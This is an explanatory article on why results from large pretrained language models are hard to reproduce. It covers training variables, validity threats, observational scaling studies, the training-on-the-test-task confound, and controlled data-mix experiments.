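# Reproducibility of Results from Large Pretrained Language Models: Which Experimental Variables Researchers Can and Cannot Control

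## What a language-model experiment has to hold fixed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its developer first trains it on trillions of tokens of general text (pretraining), usually continues on a smaller, selected mix (mid-training), and finishes with instructions, preferences or rewards (post-training). Researchers experiment on these models to learn what causes their behavior. They might test whether more mathematical text improves reasoning, or whether a new design learns faster from the same data. A result is reproducible if someone else can get it too. Reproducing results is unusually hard with these models because a result can depend on anything that went into the model, and a frontier model costs so much to train that its developer trains it only once.

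The training recipe is everything a developer can in principle set, including the data, its order, the architecture and the random seeds. A treatment is the one change to a recipe whose effect an experiment measures. The cleanest design is a controlled pretraining experiment, in which researchers train models from scratch that differ only in the treatment. Released models rarely differ in only one part of the recipe.

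The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 to succeed its Kimi K2. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, put K3's scaling efficiency, roughly the improvement a model gains from a given amount of training compute, at about 2.5 times K2's. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 32 billion of them active for any one token. K3 has 2.8 trillion, with 104 billion active, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). K3 also has a new kind of attention layer (the part of a network that relates each token to earlier ones), new connections between layers, a modified optimizer and built-in vision. In post-training, the team distilled nine specialist teacher models into one, according to the newsletter genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot credits the gain to the structural changes "together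 with refined training and data recipes", so the 2.5 figure doesn't separate the effect of any one change.

The test setup also affected the scores. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, K3 scored 91.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4. K3 used a scheme that compresses its working text once the text passes 300,000 tokens. Without the scheme, K3 scored 90.4, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

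Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. It cut hacking data before releasing the weights and says this reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If two versions of a model differ only in that data, any gap between them on a hacking test is the effect of the data. A gap between K3 and K3.1 Pro could also come from anything else that changed in the upgrade.

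### The variables, in the order they enter

The first choices concern the training text: which sources to collect, what to filter out, how to remove duplicates, how much weight to give each source and how many times to train on it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives a full account. Its appendix lists the token count, number of passes and share of the mix for every source, and keeps a row for each source that the developers listed but then left out.

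A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, and a fault here carries through every later stage. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil-first model, reports that an earlier tokenizer had erased every line break. The model had never seen a new line, so it could not represent lists, verse or indented code. The developers fixed this along with several other things, so the paper credits no later improvement to the fix alone. A new tokenizer also produces a different number of tokens from the same documents, so an experimenter can hold the text or the token count fixed, but generally not both.

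The next variable is the architecture, which includes the number and width of the layers, the kind of attention, and the way the network encodes a token's position. An architecture's performance depends on the settings used to train it. *ArchSpace* (2026) compares the Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 designs under one optimizer and one initialization scheme. It selected the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the batch size (the amount of text behind each adjustment) for the Qwen3.5 design and reused both for the OLMo 3 design. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much better the OLMo 3 design would have done with settings selected for it.

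Settings like these, which the experimenter chooses and training does not adjust, are called hyperparameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) keeps them under unusually tight control. The researchers trained a network for 500 steps on artificial strings of brackets, reset the optimizer, and then began ordinary pretraining from the resulting weights. The control run began from random weights. At any one model size, the two runs differ only in their starting weights and the 500 extra steps used to produce them. Comparisons between sizes are less controlled because the researchers lowered the learning rate at 7 billion parameters to keep training stable, so both size and learning rate changed.

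Seeds are numbers that fix a run's random choices. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) records three for a single model: 43 for its configuration, 43022 for the initial weights and 43023 for randomness during training. If a paper reported only "seed 43", readers would have to guess the other two. Hardware adds variation that seeds don't control, because chips that sum the same numbers in a different order round them differently. Hardware also breaks down, and the Agaram developers lost about three weeks on rented machines to communication timeouts between chips and trouble resuming from checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training. A restart can silently change the order of the data unless the code saves its position in the data.

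Mid-training uses relatively little data and is easy to overlook. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-trained on 100 billion, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. The mid-training mix is less than 2% of the pretraining total, but the institute designed the later mixes to improve mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction following. Researchers who compare two base models (models before post-training) without accounting for mid-training may attribute differences to trillions of tokens of web text when they came from a selected mix used later.

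Developers order the stages of post-training differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several models through the process. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before preference optimization, followed by a final alignment stage. The developers of both models released a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can examine each step. For Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the study compares only the models before and after post-training.

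Even a simple control helps identify the cause of a result. When the Agaram team added public instruction data, their model began copying passages from its input. They trained a different base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same data, and it copied too, which suggested that the data, rather than their own model, was the cause.

Finally, an evaluation has to hold fixed the wording of the prompt, the rule for sampling tokens, the scoring method and the harness, which is the software that runs a model through a task. Changing these sometimes matters little. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in another. But the settings are often reported inconsistently. For top-p, which limits how unlikely a sampled token may be, K3's launch post gives 1.0 for all results, while the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, gives 0.95 for single-step tasks. The choice of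 test can also hide damage to a model. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) warns that extending a trained model's tokenizer can degrade it in ways that multiple-choice accuracy misses, and adds tests in which the model has to write.

### The effect of one change

With this many variables, "the effect of adding mathematics" needs a definition. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, supply one, which they call the recipe-specific treatment effect:

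τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ (psi) is the training recipe and a is the treatment, a change the developer makes to that recipe. The outcome y is what the researcher measures, such as a benchmark score or the validation loss (the average error in predicting text held out from training). y(a) is the outcome with the change, and y(∅) is the outcome without it. E is the expected value, the average over the chance variation that remains. The difference between the two averages is τ (tau).

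In a hypothetical example, let ψ be a recipe for training a model with 1 billion parameters, let a be the replacement of 5% of its web text with mathematics, and let y be accuracy on a mathematics test. A laboratory trains three models with each recipe. The original recipe gives scores of 40.1, 41.0 and 41.9, an average of 41.0. The changed recipe gives 42.9, 43.2 and 45.9, an average of 44.0, so the estimate of τ is 3.0 points. With only one run of each recipe, the laboratory could have reported anything from 1.0 (42.9 − 41.9) to 5.8 (45.9 − 40.1). Suppose its next model keeps the mathematics, adds a new architecture and stricter filtering, and scores 52. The 11-point gain over 41.0 is the combined effect of the three changes and can't be attributed to any one of them.

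The laboratory in that example replaced existing text with mathematics. Had it added the mathematics to the existing text instead, the treated models would also have trained for longer. Researchers defining a treatment therefore have to state what it removes as well as what it adds. The 3.0-point gain is also specific to ψ, since a recipe already rich in mathematics might gain nothing from more.

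König and colleagues include the random seeds in ψ. Taken literally, this means that E averages only over what nobody can set, such as rounding differences between chips. But hardly anyone wants an effect that holds for only one seed, and the ideal experiment König and colleagues describe is to train many models with the treatment and many without. In practice, that means varying the seeds, as the invented laboratory did.

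### Four kinds of validity

No one can afford that experiment at frontier scale, so researchers approximate it. König and colleagues list four ways an approximation can fail, which they take from the social sciences.

A result is statistically valid if the estimate would hold up with more data. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tests bracket training in several languages and lists the gain from each run. Two Albanian runs whose labels differ only in the run number show gains of about 7% and 13%, so a researcher with only one of them would have a poor idea of the effect.

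An experiment has internal validity if the treatment caused the observed difference. Newer model families have newer architectures and need less compute to reach a given benchmark score, but the architecture may not be the cause. König and colleagues point to evidence that developers have increasingly tuned their training data toward benchmark tasks over the same years. Release date is a confounder because it influences both the architecture and the score, so the two would move together even if neither caused the other. A comparison of K2 and K3, which are a year apart, has this problem.

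An effect that is real under one training recipe may not hold under another, which is a problem of external validity. The usual worry is model size, since researchers may measure an effect in a small model and assume it holds in a large one. Other differences in training can also matter; König and colleagues cite work in which conclusions about which training data to select flipped when other hyperparameters changed.

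An experiment has construct validity if it measures what the researcher set out to measure. Privacy researchers want to know how much a model reveals of private text in its pretraining data. Since they cannot repeat the pretraining, many fine-tune a finished model on the private text instead, over several passes. Models memorize repeated text more strongly and tend to forget text they saw only once, early in pretraining. These experiments therefore measure a real effect of fine-tuning, but tend to overstate how much a model reveals from pretraining.

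König and colleagues find no cheap substitute for the full experiment that leaves all four untouched.

### Exact repetition, re-runs and new setups

People mean different things by saying a result "reproduces". The strictest meaning is exact repetition, where the same code, data, seeds and machines give the same numbers to the last bit. According to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), something close to this can be expected from many computations. König and colleagues hold, more cautiously, that a language model's recipe determines the model only up to some uncontrollable variation.

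A re-run from published materials requires less to be held fixed. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained the open model OLMo-2-1B from its released data and code, in the original data order, but changed 1.8% of the tokens for their own experiments. On 10,000 questions that the experiments did not affect, their model scored 55.15% and the original scored 55.51%. The gap is smaller than the sampling error of either score, about half a percentage point. The two models' training losses also rose and fell together over the same batches of text.

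Reaching the same finding in a new setup is a different achievement, because the numbers do not have to match. In that same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated five earlier experiments on contamination, memorization, poisoning and forgetting, and reproduced the main finding of each. Test questions that leaked into the training data four times raised scores by about one point, and 144 repetitions raised them by 19. Both increases are smaller than in the earlier study, but the model again largely forgot light contamination. Bordt was also an author of that earlier study, so the team was not entirely new. Results for training on brackets have been more mixed. One follow-up found that the benefit survives in larger models but rejected the grammatical explanation for it, and the study of several languages concluded that such training "Doesn't Always Help".

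Different claims need different kinds of reproducibility. To show that a particular checkpoint leaks private text, researchers only need to share the checkpoint and the test. A causal claim, such as that mathematical text improves reasoning, has to hold across random seeds, and a general claim has to hold across training recipes too. Repeating an experiment exactly cannot establish this, because it repeats any confounder as well. But exact repetition helps researchers find out why a new setup gives a different result, because they can re-run the original and change one thing at a time until the result changes. The National Academies add that reviews of the accumulated evidence often increase confidence more than any single replication does.

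Researchers define "reproducibility" and "replication" in conflicting ways. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), another team has "reproduced" a result when it obtains it with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" it when it builds everything anew. Until that year ACM, the main society for computing, used the two words the other way round. The National Academies' usage is close to the new one. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long distinguished repeatability from reproducibility. Under its *repeatability condition of measurement*, the procedure, operators, instruments and place all stay the same. Under its reproducibility condition, the places, operators and instruments differ, which is nearly what ACM now calls replication. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes the researcher Drummond, who sides with the metrologists: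 "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) set out definitions from six contexts and judged them "not compatible with each other". The most useful advice is in a note by the metrologists' joint committee, JCGM, which asks for a list of the conditions changed and unchanged, as far as practical.

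### What researchers can set, see or only guess

Access to the model determines how much of that list a researcher can fill in. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines and answers requests over the internet. Researchers can download an open-weight model, even if its developer withholds everything else. A fully open model also comes with its data, code and settings. The table shows the usual case for each type, but some developers disclose more or less.

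| Variable | Hosted model | Open weights | Fully open pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and filters | unknown | unknown | settable |
| Data order and seeds | unknown | unknown | settable |
| Tokenizer | observable in part | observable | settable |
| Architecture | unknown | observable | settable |
| Optimizer and hyperparameters | unknown | unknown unless reported | settable |
| Developer's training hardware | unknown | unknown unless reported | observable |
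| Mid-training | unknown | unknown unless reported | settable |
| Developer's post-training | unknown | observable in part | settable |
| Researcher's own further training | settable in part | settable | settable |
| Model version under test | observable in part | settable | settable |
| Hardware and precision at test time | unknown | settable | settable |
| Sampling settings | settable in part | settable | settable |
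| Prompt, harness and scoring | settable | settable | settable |

Kimi K3 went from a hosted model to an open-weight one within two weeks. While it was only hosted, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed its active parameter count, training datasets and training methods as undisclosed. Once the weights were released, anyone could read the architecture from the configuration file. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) did so and reported 93 layers, of which 69 use the new attention and 24 an older kind. The configuration file does not describe the training data, and König and colleagues note that the data mix is commonly missing even for open-weight models. "Open" is therefore too coarse a label for this purpose, and the European Open Source AI Index scores a model's base data, final training data, weights and training code separately.

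A hosted model can also change between one study and the next. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) tried to repeat published studies of commercial models and found that its work fitted neither of ACM's definitions. It was not reproduction, because the system under test had changed, and it was not an independent rebuild either.

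In the last column, "settable" means that nothing is withheld, even if some researchers can't afford the run. With Olmo 3, the Allen Institute released both the full pretraining mix of up to 5.9 trillion tokens and a 150-billion-token sample for researchers with less compute. An experiment on the sample has its own recipe, and whether its τ matches the full model's is a question of external validity.

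## Comparing models that other people have already trained

Researchers who can't afford to train large models can still compare the ones that developers have released. In this observational approach, each released model is a row in a table. Some columns record its developer's choices, such as the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the share of code in the data, and another records its benchmark score. The researcher then fits a regression, a formula that predicts the score from the other columns. This takes almost no training compute, and the table can include models far larger than a university could train. But the developers set every variable, so the researcher can't hold some fixed while changing another.

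### Predicting scores from design choices

The approach grew out of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to predict a model's loss or another outcome from its size, data and compute. A developer normally fits one by training models of several sizes with a single recipe. Outsiders can rarely do this, and a published model family (models that share most of a recipe but differ in size) usually has only three to five members. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore pooled 77 base models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

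They estimated training compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) as 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that gives about 8.4 × 10²³. They then reduced the scores on eight benchmarks to a few principal components, weighted combinations of scores that keep as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Within a family, a model's capability S on the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of its compute C:

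S ≈ m_f log C + k_f

The slope m and the level k differ for each family f. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks. But m and k also reflect everything about a family that the formula leaves out. A family with a high line may have better data, a better architecture or more training on benchmark questions, and the fit can't separate these effects.

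Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried to separate the effects of individual design choices by recording them for each model. Their table has 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024, the largest with 110 billion parameters. They left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so a model like Kimi K3 would not qualify. The architecture columns include network width, attention type and position encoding. The data columns give the number of tokens and the percentages of web text, code, books, reference works, academic writing and English.

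For each of 12 benchmarks, the researchers fitted a predictor of model performance with XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees. They began with only the number of parameters and training tokens, then repeatedly added the variable that reduced the error most, until no variable helped. They measured the error on models left out of the fitting. Relative to the predictor that used only size and token count, the added variables reduced the error on every benchmark, from 3% on MathQA, a mathematics test, to 28% on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage.

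Including design choices other than parameter and token counts improves predictions only modestly in absolute terms. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, guessing the median score for every model gives an average error of 12.3 points. A log-linear formula in parameters and tokens reduces the error to 8.4, and decision trees using the same two quantities reduce it to 4.0. Adding the other design choices reduces it to 3.5, so most of the improvement over the log-linear formula comes from fitting a more flexible curve.

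Liu and colleagues measured how much each column mattered using Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the columns used to make it. Model size and the number of training tokens mattered most. Among the rest, the data columns mattered more than the architecture columns, except for architecture columns that also reflect size. Models trained on more than about 20–25% code did better at programming and worse at several language tasks, and a share of 15–25% seemed the best compromise. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. These findings describe the predictor, and they are effects of training only if nothing else explains the pattern.

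The data columns also had gaps, because many developers had not disclosed their training mix. Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and used GPT-4o-mini to sort them by type, on the theory that what a model generates freely roughly reflects its training data. They checked this on models trained on three public datasets. The estimates tracked the true share closely for web text (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), less closely for code (0.68) and poorly for books (0.37). They added the estimates as extra columns rather than filling in the missing percentages. One extra column covered question words, and models that produced more of them scored higher on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers suspect that these models had trained on questions and answers.

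They then tested two of their findings with controlled pretraining. They trained models with 460 million parameters that differed only in the data mix, all with one seed and for 10 billion tokens each. The results largely agreed with the regression, except that on one measure of truthfulness, a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than one trained on 30%. This is a sensible use of an observational study, because its results can help researchers choose which experiments to pay for.

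In the largest recent study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed, rather than trying to explain individual scores. They treated this estimate as the score a developer with that much compute could hope to reach. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, it is 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

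Zhang and colleagues fitted this boundary to older models and tested it on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is fairly easy to pass, since even a boundary that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for theirs. On mathematics, the boundary kept moving up. They offer the method for planning budgets and don't claim that compute is the only thing that affects scores.

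### Why good prediction does not identify a cause

Release date is the hardest confounder to avoid, and the same study shows how much can change with it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues put the boundary on the hardest MATH problems at 3% at the start of their data and 94% at the end. The model size is the same at both points, so other changes over those years caused the rise.

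Adding the release date as a column helps only if the dates overlap. If every model with a new kind of attention is newer than every model without it, researchers cannot compare models of the same age with and without it. Even when the dates overlap, researchers can draw a causal conclusion only if the two groups are alike in every other respect that affects the score. König and colleagues point out that nobody can test this from the table. Researchers can adjust for a confounder they have measured, but the most likely one here is the data mix, which is undisclosed.

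A table of 92 models also contains far fewer than 92 independent cases. Seventeen of the models that Liu and colleagues used are from the research group EleutherAI's Pythia family, and eleven are from Salesforce's CodeGen family. The Pythia models differ in size and in whether EleutherAI removed duplicate documents from the training data, but share nearly everything else. For a question about data or architecture, they are closer to one case than to seventeen. Including related models can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is. If the predictor was fitted to results that include Pythia 12B, it may predict Pythia 6.9B's score well only because models from the same family get similar scores.

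Pooling families also blurs effects that differ between recipes. König and colleagues write what a pooled study estimates, at best, as an average of the recipe-specific effects τ:

τ̄ = E_ψ[τ(a, y; ψ)]

The average covers only the recipes ψ that happen to be in the table. If extra mathematics text raised the score by 6 points in one family and lowered it by 4 in another, the average effect would be a gain of 1 point, which is wrong for both families. Adding more families makes the average more precise, but doesn't make it apply to any particular model.

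Finally, developers choose what to release. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories test many private variants of a model and publish only the best score. This makes those laboratories' design choices look better than they are, partly because they had more attempts.

### Training on the test task

Two models can differ greatly in how much their training prepared them for a test, and nobody can observe this difference directly. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) presents a way to deal with this confounder. The paper defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training. Alibaba, for example, included instruction data in the pretraining mix for its Qwen models. The developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google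 and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which ones raised benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method of selection, which scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10% of tokens. None of this is cheating, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't treat it as such.

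They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, about when technical reports began to mention these practices. They tested them all with the same software on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Then they fitted this formula for accuracy A:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the score from random guessing and c is the level of compute, on the log scale, at which models begin to beat it. Above that level, accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

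The researchers could not remove the extra preparation from the newer models, so they gave it to every model. They fine-tuned each one on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests, and on about 600,000 worked problems for mathematics, making three passes through the data. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, far less computation than pretraining them. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and the newer models' leads on MMLU and GSM8K shrank to half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

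| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after fine-tuning all models | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | no |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | no |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 | no |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 | no |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 | no |
| MMLU Pro (harder, ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 | yes |
| MATH Level 5 (hardest problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 | yes |

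The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data with nearly the same settings. They used a lower learning rate for large models and for a few whose scores fell at the normal one. To check that the settings didn't favor older models, they tried five learning rates for each newer model on MMLU and kept the best result, and the gap was still half a point. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 also made little difference.

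The researchers also created the gap deliberately, using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model and compared the copies with the originals. Each pair shares its entire pretraining, so this experiment isolates the effect of fine-tuning. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further on the same data, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. Task training can therefore create a gap of the observed size, and the adjustment can remove nearly all of it. This makes task training the leading explanation for the gap between the actual newer and older models, though it doesn't prove that task training caused that gap.

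One of their checks, which divided the same models by language instead of date, shows how badly an observational study can mislead. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese text beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Someone running a regression might have concluded that Chinese text improves scores on English tests. After the fine-tuning, the difference was about one point on each test and no longer significant.

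### Why this is different from contamination

Contamination means that a model has seen some of the benchmark's own questions during training. A model can train on the test task without seeing them, because practice on other multiple-choice questions also helps with MMLU.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated memorized answers from skill at multiple choice by changing the format of a test. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model is not shown a list of options and the scorer checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers asked the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. If they had memorized the answers, they should have led in both formats. When the researchers put MMLU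 in cloze format, the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points. Much of their advantage on MMLU therefore came from skill at multiple choice rather than more knowledge.

Some models may still be contaminated. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with the 2025 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. They checked whether models released after the questions became public scored higher on them than their results on an older test would predict. Across 90 models, they found a small increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and they don't rule out a modest effect. It matters whether high scores come from contamination or from practice with the format, because writing new questions protects a benchmark against contamination, but models that have practiced the format will still have an advantage.

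### What the adjusted score measures

König and colleagues object that the score after fine-tuning measures how well a model adapts to a task, whereas a researcher wants to know what the model learned in pretraining. This is a threat to construct validity. Two models might reach the same score after 600,000 worked problems even though one had learned much more mathematics beforehand.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that people rarely use a base model without adapting it first, so performance after adaptation is the more useful comparison. Researchers routinely made such comparisons in the 2010s by fine-tuning language models on the same data. This is a good argument for someone choosing a model to build on, but a weaker one for someone studying the effect of an architecture or data source during pretraining.

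Two of their results address the objection more directly. Compute still predicted the adjusted scores very closely, so fine-tuning did not erase all differences between the models. The cloze version of MMLU also closed the gap without fine-tuning, so how well models adapt can't explain that result. GSM8K has no such second test, so the argument for that benchmark depends more heavily on the adjustment.

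The adjustment also needs enough of the right data to bring every model to the point where more practice no longer helps. If a gap remains, it is hard to know whether the practice was inadequate or the newer models are really better. On MMLU Pro, a gap of 2.4 points remained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that their practice questions, most of which had four options, prepared models poorly for questions with ten. When they removed six wrong options from each question, the gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Their suspicion may be right, but the same procedure could also lead researchers to dismiss a real improvement.

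Scores can depend heavily on the choice of practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose an adjustment that needs no separate dataset. The model first gets reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the correct answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. On MATH500, scores were nearly the same whether or not the test questions were used in this training.

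Wang and Heckel applied the method to versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. These versions share a base model, so their pretraining is identical and only their later training differs. In published results, they beat the base model by 27 points on average, but the gap nearly disappeared after the adjustment. The unadjusted scores came from the papers that introduced the models, so some of the change may reflect different test setups. Contamination is a separate concern in reinforcement-learning studies. One model, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of a stronger model, kept its lead, so the adjustment does not always remove an advantage.

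### An invented example: a new architecture with an 8-point lead

Suppose a researcher collects 24 released base models. Twelve use an established architecture, and the other twelve use a new one and were all released later. At equal compute, the established group averages 48% on a multiple-choice test and the new group averages 56%. The researcher then fine-tunes all 24 models on the same practice questions. The established group rises to 60% and the new group to 61%, so the new group's lead shrinks from 8 points to 1 point, with a standard error of 1.5.

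After the adjustment, the researcher can still conclude that the new models, as released, do better on this test in this format. But 7 of the 8 points in their lead disappear when every model has had the same practice, so the original lead is not good evidence that the architecture is better. The most likely explanation for most of the lead is unequal preparation for the test.

The researcher cannot attribute the 1-point difference to the architecture, because the two groups still differ in data, training settings and age. If the new models had worse data, the architecture might add much more than 1 point, and if they had better data, it might add nothing or lower the score. The researcher also has not shown that the effect is zero, because with a standard error of 1.5 points, the estimate is compatible with anything from about −2 to +4. The real study has the same limitation. On GSM8K, Dominguez-Olmedo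 and colleagues estimated that newer models had no advantage apart from task training, but with a standard error of 3.2 points, they could have missed an advantage of 6.

The architecture may still have contributed to the 7 points. Perhaps the new design learns question answering faster from the same text, which would be a real benefit, and giving every model extra practice would hide it. To find out, someone would have to train both architectures from scratch on the same data.

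## Training data as the variable under test

Researchers must train two architectures on the same data to compare them fairly. Testing the effect of the data itself requires a controlled pretraining experiment in which only the text changes. Several teams have done this with open corpora (published collections of training text), and others have used the same design to study how pretraining data affects safety.

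### What has to stay the same

A team that trains all its own models can easily give them the same architecture, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule, but a shared setting may still suit one corpus better than another. For example, a tokenizer designed for English splits text in other languages into more tokens, so a fixed number of tokens contains less text in those languages.

The amount of training is harder to equalize. Suppose a filter removes 50 billion tokens from a corpus of 500 billion. If the team makes one pass over what remains, the filtered model gets 10% less training, so the experiment measures the combined effect of removing text and training less. If the team also repeats 50 billion of the remaining tokens, both models train on the same number of tokens, but the experiment then measures the effect of replacing the removed text with repeats. Teams usually equalize tokens,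 because a lower score could otherwise just reflect a shorter run.

Duplicates and benchmark text need to be handled the same way in every corpus being compared. If a team removes repeated documents from only one corpus, it can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the sources or from the repetition. Contamination can also raise the score of a model whose training corpus still contains test questions, even if the text is no better.

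Published corpora each have their own filters and rules for removing duplicates, so comparing two corpora doesn't show which difference between them matters. To find that out, researchers have to vary the differences separately. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did some of this by training models on the Allen Institute's corpus Dolma 1.7 and on versions of it without code, without code and mathematics, and without Reddit posts.

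### Why outsiders can rarely credit the data

People often attribute a model's strong performance to better training data. Testing this requires training the same model on different data, which usually only the developer can do. Comparing released models doesn't settle the question, because their data is often undisclosed and, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, they also differ in optimizer and design.

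Publishing the corpus doesn't solve the problem. Hugging Face released two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on 350 billion tokens of the web corpus C4 and the other on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. In *open-sci-ref-0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) used their own procedure to train models of the same size on 300 billion tokens of each corpus.

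| Training procedure | Average score with C4 | Average score with FineWeb-Edu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 50.6% | 54.1% | 3.5 points |
| open-sci-ref | 54.8% | 54.9% | 0.1 points |

FineWeb-Edu looks clearly better than C4 under one procedure and no better under the other. A researcher who compared Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu model with the open-sci-ref C4 model would conclude that C4 was the better corpus. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may partly explain why the gap between the corpora differs between the two procedures.

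Nezhurina and colleagues compared EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens in many languages, with an open-sci-ref model of the same size trained on only 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. EuroLLM averaged 52% on English benchmarks, and the open-sci-ref model averaged 55%. In the first version of their paper, they took this as a sign that mixing languages can substantially weaken a model's English. In the second version, they correctly say that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the languages, because the two models differ in many other ways.

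### DataDecide: 25 corpora at 14 sizes

DataDecide is the largest open set of models built for comparing training data. Magnusson and colleagues used 25 corpora, some of them well-known collections and others variants with a different filter or mix. They trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest models. A formula set the learning rate and batch size from model size, so corpora compared at the same size shared those settings.

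The researchers tested whether small training runs favor the same corpora as large ones. They ranked 25 corpora by the average score of 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over three complete runs. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they then checked whether the higher-ranked corpus also scored higher with small models. It did for about 80% of pairs with 150-million-parameter models, compared with 50% expected by chance. The small models therefore gave the wrong order for roughly 60 pairs, using around 2% of the compute of the large runs.

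Some of those errors are unavoidable, because the large runs are noisy too. At 1 billion parameters, runs that differed only in their seeds had a standard deviation as high as 2 points for some corpora. If two corpora differ by less than that, even three runs of each may not be enough to show which is better.

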